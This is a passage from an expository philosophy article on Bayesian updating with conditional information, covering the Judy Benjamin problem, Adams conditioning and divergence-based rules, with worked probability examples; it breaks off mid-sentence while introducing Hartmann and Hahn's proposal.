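The argument can also be used against the rule. If there is some chance that headquarters will rule out a Red area, and Judy should then have 2/3 for Blue, her probability for Blue must fall after some other message for the average to equal her prior of 1/2. McCutcheon concludes that those who accept 2/3 in the limit must accept a value below 1/2 for some intermediate odds, but minimum relative entropy never gives a value that low.

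### Counting tiles

Another defence relies on counting. We divide the map into many small tiles of equal size and treat every selection of tiles as a candidate for the area where Judy may still be. We then keep only the selections that contain three times as many tiles from R∧H as from R∧¬H, treat these as equally likely, and calculate the average share of Blue tiles across them.

The message places no restriction on the Blue tiles, so a typical selection includes half of them. In Red territory, the most common way to get a ratio of 3 to 1 is to include about 61% of the tiles in R∧H and 20% of those in R∧¬H, which is about 41% of all Red tiles. If the tiles are small, the average share of Blue is therefore about 0.55, and it approaches 2/3 as the odds in the message become more extreme. This apparently neutral method therefore favours Blue, as minimum relative entropy does, but it gives a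 different figure.

The problem is that the method assumes Judy was already almost certain that headquarters would report odds very close to even. If every selection of small tiles is equally likely, almost all of them contain nearly equal numbers from the two Red areas. The method avoids a foreseeable shift towards Blue because Judy thinks the messages that would cause a large shift will practically never come. In the story, she has no such expectation and isn't astonished by odds of 3 to 1.

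### An informant who leaves nothing out

Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, offers a different reason for Judy to favour Blue. On the usual interpretation, someone who minimises relative entropy tries to stay as uncertain as the evidence allows. Vasudevan thinks Judy is instead being charitable to her informant by assuming that his report leaves out no relevant information.

A complete report of a ratio does have this effect in the following case. Suppose the army dropped thousands of soldiers, Judy among them, each into a quadrant chosen at random. The officer knows only that exactly three quarters of those who landed in Red territory landed in the Headquarters area. A split this uneven is more likely in a small group than in a large one, so the ratio is evidence that fewer than half of the soldiers landed in Red territory. As the number of soldiers grows, the expected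 share in Red approaches 0.467, the figure that minimum relative entropy gives. If the officer has nothing else to report, Judy should adopt this figure as her probability of being in Red territory.

But the figure doesn't depend on charity alone. It also depends on the ratio being a count of people who landed independently of one another, and, as with the tiles, Judy would have expected a nearly even split. In van Fraassen's story, the officer has listened to what the patrol remembers of its movements. If their account fits R∧H three times as well as R∧¬H, Judy's new probability for Blue depends on how well the account fits Blue territory, which the officer didn't mention. If the fit is 1 with R∧¬H and 3 with R∧H, then a fit of 2 with Blue, their average, leaves Blue at 1/2. A fit of 3 raises Blue to 0.6, and a fit of 1 lowers it to 1/3. Minimum relative entropy in effect sets the fit with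 Blue at about 2.28, and the assumption that the officer was forthcoming doesn't explain why.

McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, also rejects the appeal to charity. He compares the example that led Vasudevan to this interpretation with a new one that supports minimising the inverse relative entropy, which leaves the probability of Blue at 1/2. He concludes that the original rule's hidden assumptions must be something other than charity.

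### Leaving the answer indeterminate

Leendert Huisman argues in *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* (2014) that Judy shouldn't settle on a single probability if she cannot tell how well her account fits Blue territory. On his view, the rational response to a message like the officer's is generally a family of probability functions. He extends the proposal to every kind of information that people usually handle by minimising relative entropy.

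The proposal avoids an unexplained preference for Blue, and it fits the fact that different ways of filling in the story give so many different answers. How serious its drawback is depends on the size of the family. If Judy admits every function with Q(H|R) = 3/4, her probability for Blue goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 up to, but not including, 1. She could foresee this, because any other odds would have the same effect, and it seems strange that she should expect to lose a definite opinion about Blue just by learning how to divide up Red. A smaller family would leave her with a more definite opinion, but to decide which functions to leave out she would need some idea of what the officer knew and why he said what he did.

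## Adams conditioning

In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (2005), Richard Bradley introduced a rule that determines the probability Judy's message left open. If learning changes the probability of B given A but gives no reason to change the probability of A, the probability of A stays the same. Bradley called the rule Adams conditioning because of its affinity with Ernest Adams's theory of conditionals.

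Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, gives the example of being told that a magpie disturbed with young in the nest may dive-bomb the intruder. This considerably raised his probability for an attack given young in the nest, but he could not find a proposition to condition on. Facts about the biology of magpies no doubt support his new belief, but he is largely ignorant of them. What he heard does imply that either the magpie has no young or it will attack anyone who comes too close. But conditioning on that would lower his probability that there are young in the nest, even though he bases that probability on statistics. Bradley concludes that a change in conditional belief can be basic, meaning that it need not result from conditioning on any fact.

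### The formula and where it comes from

Suppose learning changes the probability of B given A from P(B|A) to Q(B|A). According to Adams conditioning, for every X,

Q(X) = P(¬A∧X) + P(A)·[Q(B|A)·P(X|A∧B) + Q(¬B|A)·P(X|A∧¬B)].

The formula follows from two assumptions:

1. Independence: Q(A) = P(A).
2. Rigidity: Q(X|A∧B) = P(X|A∧B) for every X, and the same holds given A∧¬B and given ¬A.

To derive it, start from the law of total probability for the three cells:

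Q(X) = Q(¬A)·Q(X|¬A) + Q(A∧B)·Q(X|A∧B) + Q(A∧¬B)·Q(X|A∧¬B).

Independence implies that Q(¬A) = P(¬A), Q(A∧B) = P(A)·Q(B|A), and Q(A∧¬B) = P(A)·Q(¬B|A). Rigidity lets us replace the new probabilities of X given each of these cells with the old ones, which gives Bradley's formula.

The formula also implies both assumptions. If X is A, the first term is zero and the bracket adds to 1, so Q(A) = P(A). Replacing X with X∧A∧B leaves only P(A)·Q(B|A)·P(X|A∧B), and dividing this by Q(A∧B) gives Q(X|A∧B) = P(X|A∧B). The same method works for the other two cells. So anyone who rejects the formula in some case must reject at least one of the assumptions in that case.

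Suppose you are waiting for Rosa, who set out for a meeting by bus or by car. You think there is a 40% chance that she took the bus and, if she did, a 25% chance that she was delayed. A colleague tells you that the bus company was short of drivers this morning, so if Rosa took the bus, there is a 75% chance that she was delayed. Rosa could not have known this when she left. You want to know how likely she is to miss the start of the meeting.

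| | Before | After | Probability that she misses the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, delayed | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| Bus, not delayed | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Car | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The news raises the probability that she misses the start from 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.45 to 0.27 + 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.59. Adams conditioning multiplies the probability of everything in the first row by 0.75/0.25, or 3, multiplies everything in the second row by 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, and leaves the third row alone. Minimum relative entropy would also have cut the probability that she took the bus, from 0.40 to 0.28, although the shortage of drivers had nothing to do with her choice.

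If your colleague had been certain of the delay, the first row would have received all of the 0.40, and the probability that Rosa misses the start would have been 0.66. Conditioning on the material conditional would instead have reduced the probability that she took the bus to 0.14. Adams conditioning also works when the consequent has more than two outcomes. If the reported odds of no delay, a short delay and a long delay are 1 to 1 to 2, Douven and Romeijn divide each number by the total, so the new probabilities given that Rosa took the bus are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

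For Judy Benjamin, the rule gives the intuitive answer. This answer was bound to meet all three desiderata, because the first is the input to the rule and the other two are Rigidity and Independence applied to her case. The case therefore supports the rule only as far as one already trusts the intuitions behind the desiderata.

Less trivially, the rule gives Judy the same beliefs whether the officer reports odds of 3 to 1 for the Headquarters area or 1 to 3 for the Second Company area, unlike Jeffrey conditioning on the material conditional. No report of odds within Red territory can change her probability for Blue, so she cannot foresee the rise that let a bookmaker profit under minimum relative entropy. McCutcheon's problem remains, because his rewording gives the message a different antecedent, and the rule then holds a different probability fixed.

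### The converse of Jeffrey conditioning and a case of it

Bradley describes Adams conditioning as in a sense the "exact complement" of Jeffrey conditioning. For the partition {bus, car}, a glimpse of Rosa's car in the car park would change the probabilities of bus and car, but not the probability of a delay given each of them. Your colleague's remark instead changes the probability of a delay given the bus, but not the probabilities of bus and car.

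Yet Adams conditioning is also a special case of Jeffrey conditioning, as Douven and Romeijn point out. The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different partitions. If you divide the first cell, the partition becomes {bus and delayed, bus and not delayed, car}. Your colleague's remark changes the probabilities of these three cells to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. The probabilities conditional on each cell stay the same, so Jeffrey's formula gives 0.59 again.

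Philosophers had generally thought Judy's problem showed that conditioning and Jeffrey conditioning cannot model every rational change of belief. Douven and Romeijn conclude that Jeffrey's rule can solve it, and that the solution also minimises inverse relative entropy, a measure of distance. McNamara proves a further equivalence with Jeffrey conditioning over sequences of worlds.

Jeffrey's formula needs the probability of every cell, however, and the message gives only the ratio between two of them. You can treat the unchanged probability of the bus as an input to Jeffrey's rule, or build it into the rule as a condition for applying it. Douven and Romeijn think that little depends on this choice, since the line between an input and a condition of applicability seems vague. They are right about the arithmetic, but either way the hearer needs a reason to keep the probability of A fixed, and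 neither formula provides one.

### Two axioms for three rules

A more general argument for the rule comes from Dietrich, List and Bradley (2012), in *A Joint Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*. They represent what a person learns as a set of probability functions, namely all those compatible with her experience. Learning that E is true corresponds to the functions that give E probability 1. Your colleague's remark corresponds to those on which a delay has probability 0.75 given the bus, together with those that give the bus probability 0. They then propose two axioms:

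1. Responsiveness: the person's new probability function belongs to this set.
2. Conservativeness: if the input is "silent" on a conditional probability, that probability stays the same.

The axioms conflict if an input counts as silent on a probability whenever it allows that probability to take any value. Suppose you think it 50% likely that Richard has gone out, 80% likely that he is wearing a jacket if he has, and 20% likely if he hasn't, so that the overall probability of a jacket is 0.5. You then learn that the probability he has gone out is 0.9. This input allows any value for the overall probability of a jacket, for the probability given that he is out, and for the probability given that he is in, so it counts as silent on each. But you can't keep all three unchanged, because the two conditional probabilities now imply an overall probability of 0.74. Dietrich and colleagues prove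 that, with three or more possible worlds, no rule that covers all the inputs of Jeffrey conditioning satisfies both axioms on this definition.

They therefore define silence more strictly. The input is silent on a probability only if that probability can still take any value after all the other parts of the belief state are fixed, in any way the input allows. The input about Richard is not silent on the overall probability that he wears a jacket. If he never wears one indoors, for example, that probability cannot exceed 0.9. The input is still silent on the probability that he wears a jacket given that he is out, so conservativeness requires this probability to stay the same, as Jeffrey conditioning does.

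The same definition applies to Rosa. Even with the probability of a delay given the bus fixed at 0.75, and all other probabilities conditional on the bus or on the car also fixed, the probability that she took the bus can be anything from 0 to 1. The input is therefore silent on that probability, and also on the probabilities conditional on each of the three cells. Conservativeness thus yields both Independence and Rigidity, responsiveness supplies the new value of Q(B|A), and Adams conditioning follows. The harder half of the proof is to find every other probability on which the input is silent and check that the rule preserves it.

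The theorem is that conditioning, Jeffrey conditioning and Adams conditioning are each the only responsive and conservative rule for their own kind of input. It also covers a fourth rule, for someone who learns a complete new probability function given each cell of a partition. *Belief revision generalized*, the 2016 journal version by Dietrich, List and Bradley, proves the result only for the first two rules and reports that it extends to Adams conditioning.

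A defender of minimum relative entropy would reject conservativeness. An input can permit any probability for A and still be evidence about A. For example, the uneven split among Vasudevan's soldiers was evidence that few of them had landed in Red territory. The axioms are appropriate when the set of permitted functions captures everything relevant that the person learned, and the dispute about Judy is largely about whether it does.

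The theorem also has an awkward consequence for strict conditionals. Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014), in *A Unified Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*, count something as an input to Adams's rule only if it gives a positive probability to every outcome that is possible given A. A strict conditional gives ¬B probability 0 given A, so it does not qualify. It is compatible with exactly those functions on which A∧¬B has probability 0, and so A⊃B has probability 1. That is an input to ordinary conditioning, so the axioms require the hearer to condition on the material conditional. If your colleague puts the chance of a delay at 99.9%, the probability that Rosa took the bus stays at 0.40. If he puts it at 100%, that probability falls to 0.14.

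This is the same jump at certainty that van Fraassen and colleagues objected to in the intuitive answer to Judy's problem. Bradley's own formula avoids the jump because it allows Q(B|A) to be 1, which Douven and Romeijn need in order to cover the case of Sarah and her sundowners. The axioms therefore support Adams conditioning for non-strict conditionals and contradict it for strict ones. One can reply that a set of probability functions leaves out part of what Sarah learned from Marian. That seems true, but it might also leave out part of what a hearer learns from a non-strict conditional.

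### When the antecedent should move

Bradley's own counterexamples concern actions. If you are about to leave for an appointment and learn that you will probably be late if you take the bus, the bus becomes less attractive and you become less likely to take it. Unlike Rosa, who had already left, you can still act on the news, even though the conditional could have the same wording.

Jeffrey conditioning has the corresponding problem. If you gather that someone is going to take the bus, you may infer that he knows it is reliable, and lower your probability that he will be late given that he takes it. Both rules assume that the evidence for A and the evidence for B given A are independent, and Bradley doubts that this is true in general.

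When both probabilities change, you can apply the two rules in succession. Suppose you start with the same probabilities as in Rosa's case, and the news about the drivers lowers the probability that you will take the bus to 0.1. Adams conditioning sets the probability of a delay given the bus to 0.75, and Jeffrey conditioning on {bus, car} then sets the probability of the bus to 0.1. The order makes no difference, and the probability of missing the start comes to about 0.52. But you have to supply the 0.1 yourself, because neither rule determines how far to lower the probability of taking the bus.

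Adams conditioning alone also gives the wrong result for Harry and Betty. It leaves unchanged Harry's probability that Sue passed her exam, which should rise, and Betty's probability that Kevin passed his driving test, which should fall. McNamara quotes Douven and Romeijn's own estimate that the rule "covers most of the cases of learning a conditional" but not all.

### Kate, Henry and a fixed consequent

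In the jeweller case, Kate hears that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. She should become more confident that Henry is not the robber and keep her opinion about whether he is the gunman. With the same starting probabilities as before, Adams conditioning instead leaves her opinion about whether he is the robber unchanged and makes her more confident that he is the gunman.

| | Before | Adams conditioning | Consequent held fixed |
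|---|---|---|---|
| Robbed and shot him | 0.040 | 0.400 | 0.040 |
| Robbed him only | 0.360 | 0 | 0 |
| Shot him only | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Neither | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.948 |
| Henry is the robber | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.040 |
| Henry is the gunman | 0.052 | 0.412 | 0.052 |

Under this rule, the probability that a man Kate thought almost incapable of shooting anyone has done so rises to about 41%. Conditioning on the material conditional also gave a wrong probability for the gunman, but it was off by only about three percentage points.

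Douven and Romeijn propose a counterpart of Adams conditioning that keeps the probability of the consequent fixed. Applying Adams conditioning to the contrapositive, "If Henry didn't shoot the jeweller, he didn't rob him", whose antecedent is the negation of the original consequent, gives the last column. Both sentences exclude the same possibility, that Henry robbed the jeweller without shooting him. The inspector could have used either one to report the same testimony, so Kate should choose between the two rules based on her grounds for belief, not his wording. She has strong grounds for thinking Henry harmless and weaker ones for thinking him the robber.

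Some cases fall between these two. Suppose Kate knows that Henry badly needed cash, which makes him a plausible robber, but she still finds it hard to imagine him shooting anyone. She has to trade one belief off against the other. Douven and Romeijn let her assign weights to the possibilities, with higher weights for those whose probabilities she is more reluctant to change. Adams conditioning is a limiting case of this method.

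### Failures of the other assumption

Independence has attracted most of the criticism, but Rigidity can fail too, even in the sundowners story. Adams conditioning correctly leaves the chance of rain at 0.30 and makes Sarah certain that there will be no sundowners if it rains. The problem concerns her belief about D, the obstacle that would prevent the sisters from sitting inside. She initially gave D a probability of 0.1 whatever the weather.

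| | Before | Adams conditioning | Conditioning on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, D (no sundowners) | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rain, no D | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| No rain, D | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| No rain, no D | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |

Adams conditioning makes D certain if it rains, but rigidity given "no rain" keeps the probability of D at 0.1 if the day is dry. Sarah therefore treats the wedding booking as dependent on the weather, although the two are unrelated. If she then phones the hotel and confirms that something does rule out the inside area, conditioning on D raises her probability for rain from 0.30 to 0.30/0.37, or about 0.81. Adams conditioning gives the right answer about rain and sundowners only if D is ignored.

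The rule also gives no answer when P(B|A) is 0 and the new value is higher. The formula then requires P(X|A∧B), which is undefined because A∧B had probability 0, leaving no ratios within it to preserve. This can easily happen in conversation. If Sarah had been certain at first that she and Marian could sit inside in the rain, the rule could not have handled Marian's news. Conditioning on the material conditional would give a terrible answer here, making Sarah certain that it won't rain. *Imaginary Kinematics* (2018) proposes a replacement, "Adams' imaging", for cases where A was possible but B given A was not. It builds on imaging, an update that moves probability to the most similar worlds that remain and so does not need a positive starting value to rescale.

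### Rule or judgement

One could restrict Adams conditioning to cases where learning the conditional is irrelevant to its antecedent and nothing else changes. Bradley considers an argument that requiring nothing else to change is enough. If a shift in the probability of B given A fully represents what you learned, you have no reason to change the probability of A, and if you do have such a reason, you misdescribed what you learned. He finds this argument insufficient because it assumes that the grounds for the two beliefs are independent, and the bus examples show that they need not be. He concludes that one should regard all forms of conditioning as tools in what Jeffrey called "the art of judgement" rather than as rules of inductive logic.

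Douven and Romeijn largely agree. They don't explain where Kate's weights come from, except to suggest that the weights are connected with her other beliefs and may change as she learns more. They think choosing the weights, or choosing between the rules, may be an art or a skill. They compare it to Jeffrey's example of a cloth seen in bad light, where no rule determines how a glimpse should change one's probabilities for the possible colours.

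The comparison is partly fair, because someone who applies ordinary conditioning also has to judge whether Rigidity holds, as did the person who saw a spot on the ball while overhearing that somebody had painted the others. But she could add what she overheard to her evidence and condition on all of it. A hearer who decides that a conditional bears on its antecedent has no similar remedy within Adams conditioning, and has to find the new probability of A some other way.

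The restriction still has content. Before you do any calculation, you can tell that the shortage of drivers is irrelevant to how Rosa travelled but relevant to how you will travel, because you know who could have acted on the news. However, this judgement depends on facts that are neither in the sentence nor in the three probabilities that the formula uses.

In principle, a hearer could calculate the new probability of A by conditioning on the fact that the speaker said what he did. She would need prior probabilities for everything he might have said, and Dietrich and colleagues object that such models credit people with opinions about events they have never considered. They quote Diaconis and Zabell, who called assigning such probabilities to many kinds of sensory experience "forced, unrealistic, or impossible". The objection has less force for Judy than for someone trying to make out a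 voice on a bad line, because an officer's possible radio messages are far easier to list than possible sensations.

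## Other measures of distance between old and new beliefs

Adams conditioning keeps the probability of the antecedent fixed because its formula requires it, whereas minimum relative entropy finds the smallest change that fits the message. But relative entropy is only one way to measure the size of a change, and minimizing another measure, inverse relative entropy, leads to Adams conditioning. Van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman pointed out in 1986 that other measures handle plain facts equally well but give different answers to the Judy Benjamin problem, and they saw no principled way to choose. Eva and colleagues disagree, arguing that a concern for accurate beliefs singles out inverse relative entropy.

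### Measures that agree about plain facts

The candidates belong to a family called f-divergences. To calculate one, add up over all possibilities w

P(w) · f( Q(w)/P(w) ),

where f is a convex function (its graph curves upwards) and f(1) = 0. The ratio Q(w)/P(w) is the factor by which the probability of w changes. If nothing changes, every ratio is 1 and the sum is 0.

Eva and colleagues prove that minimising an f-divergence gives Jeffrey conditioning whenever experience fixes the probabilities of the cells of a partition. This is because f is convex. Suppose a cell contains two equally likely possibilities and its probability has to double. You could double both, or triple one and leave the other unchanged. The average factor is 2 either way, but the average of f(3) and f(1) is higher than f(2), so doubling both is the smaller change. Jeffrey's rule also multiplies every probability in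 a cell by the same factor, which preserves their ratios.

Squared Euclidean distance, the sum of (Q(w) − P(w))², depends on differences instead of ratios. Minimising it adds the same amount to every possibility in a cell, however improbable that possibility was. Levinstein showed that this can badly distort unrelated beliefs. Suppose you are 90% sure that the car behind a door is red, give ghosts a 1% chance of existing, and think the two questions are unrelated. A glimpse of the car then lowers your probability that it is red to 5%. The rule adds 0.425 to "not red, no ghosts" and 0.425 to "not red, ghosts", so your probability for ghosts rises to about 43%, whereas Jeffrey conditioning leaves it at 1%.

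Squared distance also makes Judy's answer depend on how she divides up the map. Wroński (2018), in *In Good Form*, calculates that her probability for Blue territory becomes 7/13 if she treats Blue as a single possibility and 5/9 if she divides it into its two quadrants. With an f-divergence, the division makes no difference.

### Four answers for Judy

When someone learns a new value for Q(B|A), every f-divergence preserves the ratios between probabilities within each of A∧B, A∧¬B and ¬A, so only Q(A) remains to be found. Eva and colleagues derive a number l for each of four well-known f-divergences. Dividing the old odds of A by l gives the new odds. In the table, p is the old probability of B given A and p′ is the new one. The last two columns give Judy's new probability for Red territory if the officer reports a probability of 3/4 or 0.99 for the Headquarters area given Red.

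| Measure | f(x) | l | Q(R), report of 3/4 | Q(R), report of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | x ln x | (p′/p)^p′ · ((1−p′)/(1−p))^(1−p′) | 0.467 | 0.346 |
| Hellinger | (1−√x)² | 1 / (√(pp′) + √((1−p)(1−p′)))² | 0.483 | 0.375 |
| Chi-squared | (x−1)² | p′²/p + (1−p′)²/(1−p) | 0.444 | 0.338 |
| Inverse relative entropy | −ln x | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Only the inverse version gives the intuitive answer. Some of the infinitely many other f-divergences raise the probability of the antecedent, though Eva and colleagues describe those as mathematically complex and say that philosophers have not considered them.

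Wroński helps explain why relative entropy lowers the probability of Red by considering a two-part message. The officer tells Judy that if she is in Red territory, the probability that she is in its Headquarters area is 3/4, and gives a second probability for the Headquarters area if she is in Blue. If the second probability is also 3/4, Red stays at 1/2. If it is 1/3, which is closer to what she already believed, Red falls to about 0.48. If it is 9/10, Red rises to about 0.56. Relative entropy moves probability away from the territory where the message changes her beliefs more. The inverse version keeps Red at 1/2 in every case.

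### Why the inverse version gives Adams conditioning

Inverse relative entropy is the sum of P(w)·ln(P(w)/Q(w)). Like relative entropy, it splits into parts. When someone learns Q(B|A), these are:

1. the inverse relative entropy between her old and new beliefs about whether A is true;
2. P(A) multiplied by the inverse relative entropy between her old and new beliefs about B given A;
3. the changes within A∧B, A∧¬B and ¬A, each weighted by the cell's old probability.

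The message fixes part 2 completely. With ordinary relative entropy, the weight on this part was Q(A), so Judy could reduce the total by becoming less confident that she was in Red territory. Here the weight is P(A), which she cannot change. She therefore minimizes the total by making the other two parts zero, which she does by setting Q(A) = P(A) and keeping the old probabilities within each cell. These are the Independence and Rigidity assumptions from which Bradley's formula follows.

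### The argument from accuracy

Agreement with intuitions about Judy is a weak reason to prefer one measure in general, and Eva and colleagues want a better one. They start from Leitgeb and Pettigrew's norm that a person should use her old beliefs to judge which of the belief functions that fit the evidence has the lowest expected inaccuracy, and adopt that one. This requires a score for inaccuracy. The logarithmic score is −ln Q(w), where w is the true possibility. The Brier score is (1 − Q(w))² plus the squares of the probabilities of the other possibilities. Both are strictly proper, meaning that anyone who uses either score expects her present beliefs to be more accurate than any others.

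The expected logarithmic inaccuracy of Q, by her old beliefs P, is the sum of −P(w)·ln Q(w). Subtracting the expected inaccuracy of P itself leaves the sum of P(w)·ln(P(w)/Q(w)), which is inverse relative entropy. Doing the same with the Brier score gives squared Euclidean distance, and each strictly proper score yields a Bregman divergence. According to a theorem that Eva and colleagues take from the statistics literature, only one measure is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence, and it is inverse relative entropy when a person is looking for the best Q. So she should use inverse relative entropy if she wants both to agree with Jeffrey conditioning about plain facts and to minimise expected inaccuracy. The order of P and Q matters here, and Eva and colleagues credit McCutcheon with correcting an error about it in an earlier draft.

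Someone who prefers the Brier score will not be persuaded straight away. Eva and colleagues reply that they derive the logarithmic score from two norms that many philosophers accept, rather than assuming it is best, and they count this as new evidence in its favour. This is a reasonable reply to someone with no settled view about scores, but a person with independent reasons to prefer the Brier score could equally well keep it and reject the norm about expected inaccuracy.

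That norm is open to doubt in Judy's case. Wroński notes the worry that it has a person calculate expected inaccuracy using beliefs she already knows to be incompatible with her evidence. When she learns a plain fact, she can at least limit the calculation to the possibilities the fact leaves open. But the officer's message rules out none of the quadrants, so Judy would have to use her old even odds within Red territory, which he has just told her are wrong.

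The argument also depends on which probabilities are scored. *Update on updating* (2020), a blog post, considers a person who scores her probability for every proposition separately and adds the scores. Suppose three possibilities have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and she learns that the third is false. Conditioning gives 0.75 and 0.25, but with this way of scoring, every strictly proper score gives 0.7 and 0.3 because it splits the lost 0.2 equally. The logarithmic score that Eva and colleagues use avoids this result because it depends only on the probability of the true possibility, so their argument needs this form of the score.

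### What happens at certainty

If the officer reports a probability of exactly 1, l becomes 1/p for relative entropy, Hellinger and chi-squared, so the odds of Red are multiplied by 1/2 and Q(R) is 1/3. Conditioning on the material conditional gives the same answer. The column for 0.99 suggests that Q(R) approaches 1/3 gradually under all three measures.

The inverse rule keeps the probability of Red at 1/2 even when the report is 0.99 or 0.999999. At exactly 1, Q(R∧¬H) must be 0, and the term for that quadrant, 0.25·ln(0.25/0), is infinite. Every probability function that fits the message is then infinitely far from Judy's old beliefs, so none is closer than the others. Eva and colleagues nevertheless state that minimising any f-divergence, including the inverse one, gives the same result as conditioning on A⊃B in the strict case. To prove this, they treat the conditional as a plain fact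 learned with certainty, and in an appendix they limit their formula for the inverse version to values of p′ below 1.

Ordinary conditioning runs into the same infinity, since it also gives probability 0 to things that used to be possible. The usual remedy is to require Q(E) = 1 − ε, find the best function, and take the limit as ε goes to 0, which gives conditioning on E. For a strict conditional, however, there are two natural ways to take the limit.

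| What is set to 1 − ε | Q(R∧H) | Q(R∧¬H) | Q(Blue) | Q(R) as ε shrinks to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(R⊃H) | (1−ε)/3 | ε | 2(1−ε)/3 | 1/3 |
| Q(H\|R) | (1−ε)/2 | ε/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both sets of requirements end up at the same place, with no probability on R∧¬H, yet the answers stay apart. To see why, note that minimising inverse relative entropy is the same as maximising

0.25·ln Q(R∧H) + 0.25·ln Q(R∧¬H) + 0.5·ln Q(Blue).

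If the message fixes the ratio between the two Red quadrants, lowering Q(R) lowers the probability of both. The two Red terms have a combined weight of 0.5, equal to Blue's, so Q(R) stays at 1/2 however small ε is. At certainty, the middle term is infinite whatever Judy does. If she drops it, Red has only half the weight of Blue, and Q(R) falls to 1/3. Conditioning on the material conditional amounts to dropping this term, which nothing in the measure justifies.

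Eva and colleagues defend treating strict and non-strict conditionals differently. They say that a non-strict conditional only redistributes probability among the ways A can be true, so it does not make A more informative as a strict one does. The distinction is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter so much. Judy's probability for Red would differ by a sixth depending on whether the officer meant 0.999999 or 1, and nobody could tell from his tone which he meant.

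The jump causes a further problem in the sundowners story. To keep the chance of rain fixed, Eva and colleagues need the hidden obstacle if Sarah takes Marian's remark to mean that drinks are 100% certain to be off if it rains, but not if she takes it to mean 99.9%. Yet the intuition about rain is the same in both cases. The accuracy argument also cannot help with the strict (100%) case, because every function that satisfies a strict conditional has infinite expected inaccuracy.

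### Lena the scientist

Even below certainty, a rule that always keeps Q(A) = P(A) is too rigid. Eva and colleagues illustrate this with Lena, a scientist considering several rival theories, each of which makes a particular experimental result unlikely. An assistant then tells her that someone miscalculated, and that the result is very probable if the first theory is true.

If Lena already strongly expects the result, the correction should make her more confident in the theory. If she strongly expects the result not to occur, it should make her less confident. If she has no view about the result, her confidence in the theory should stay the same. The inverse rule gives the right answer only in this last case.

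Eva and colleagues therefore add a step before the update. The hearer first looks at her prior probability for the consequent, P(B). If it is above 1/2, she interprets the conditional as requiring Q(A) > P(A) as well as the new value of Q(B|A). If it is below 1/2, she requires Q(A) < P(A), and if it is exactly 1/2, she requires Q(A) = P(A). She then minimises inverse relative entropy subject to both requirements. This lets them say that the update rule never varies and that only the interpretation of the evidence depends on context. Because 1/2 is a rather arbitrary threshold, they also offer a version in which Q(A) stays fixed whenever P(B) lies between 1 − t and t, where t is the probability at which a person counts as believing something.

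However, the strategy determines only the direction in which Lena should change her probability for the theory, not the amount. Inverse relative entropy increases steadily as Q(A) moves away from P(A). If Lena gave the theory 0.2 and must now give it more, 0.21 is closer than 0.3, and 0.201 is closer still. The requirement forbids 0.2 itself, so there is no minimum among the permitted values.

### Rain dances and ski trips

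In *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*, Günther and Trpin (2022) argue that the strategy often gets even the direction wrong, and they give a counterexample to each of its three parts.

- **P(B) above 1/2.** Bob's friend Laura regularly performs a rain dance, and he doesn't know why. Sarah tells him that Laura hopes to end dry weather this way, and that she will dance tomorrow if the sun is out. Bob already expected a dance, so the strategy makes him more confident of sunshine.
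- **P(B) below 1/2.** In the ski trip story, Harry thinks it unlikely that Sue's father will take her skiing. If Tom's remark makes the trip 99% certain given that she passed, instead of 100%, the conditional is non-strict. The strategy then lowers Harry's probability that she passed, which ought to rise.
- **P(B) equal to 1/2.** If Harry starts out undecided about the trip, the strategy keeps the probability that she passed fixed, and it still ought to rise.

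The strategy's success in Judy's case also depends on her starting probabilities. Had she begun with a probability of 0.6 for being in a Headquarters area, the strategy would have made her more confident that she was in Red territory, although the officer would have told her no more about that than in the original case. Günther and Trpin suspect that the strategy was reverse engineered, and that it fits Lena's three cases because it was built to fit them.

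Günther and Trpin also complain that the strategy covers only the propositions A and B. Harry's probabilities cover only the exam and the trip, so the ski outfit cannot affect his answer, although Eva and colleagues relied on the outfit when defending the material conditional. Günther and Trpin try to repair this by having the hearer update on every relevant plain fact before comparing P(B) with 1/2. Harry's result then depends on whether the outfit makes the trip more likely than not. They doubt that it does, since many people buy ski clothes without being taken skiing by their father.

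To make this doubt precise, suppose Harry gives the trip a probability of 0.1 whether or not Sue passed, and thinks she would buy an outfit with probability 0.8 if there is a trip and 0.15 if there is not. Seeing the outfit raises the probability of the trip to only 0.37, so even the repaired strategy lowers the probability that she passed. But if he infers from Tom's remark that her father promised the trip as a reward, as in the earlier treatment, the probability that she passed should rise from 0.20 to about 0.48.

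Another of their objections to the repaired version is weaker. They say that even if Sarah first updates on the obstacle to sitting inside, the strategy makes her less confident of rain, because she still thinks that she and Marian will probably have sundowners. But once she is certain of the obstacle, she is already certain that rain would rule out sundowners, so Marian's conditional adds nothing and the strategy does not apply.

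Günther and Trpin conclude that the strategy may suit conditionals whose consequent is evidence about the antecedent, but not those whose antecedent causes the consequent. For example, someone who expects a match to go ahead should not come to doubt that it will rain just because they learn that the match will be cancelled if it rains.

It may be better to distinguish cases by the source of the hearer's opinion of B. Lena's expectation of the result rests on past experience that is independent of the theories, so it supports a theory that predicts the result. If Bob had seen Laura packing her costume for tomorrow, Sarah's remark would give him a reason to expect sunshine. Without such evidence, even a strong expectation of a dance is no evidence about the weather, so a threshold for P(B) cannot separate these cases.

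### Raising the probability of "A and B"

Stephan Hartmann, who helped devise the three-way strategy, later changed the approach in a different way. In *How to Revise Beliefs from Conditionals*, Hartmann and Hahn (2021) first point out a fault in minimising relative entropy subject to a value for Q(B|A). A stronger conditional can have a weaker effect. With one of their sets of starting values for the ski trip story, Harry's probability that Sue passed rises from 0.30 to 0.42 if the reported chance of a trip given a pass is about 0.73, but only to about 0.35 if that chance is 1.

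They propose that a hearer who learns "if A, then B" should raise the probability of A∧B instead. For some strength α between 0 and 1, she sets

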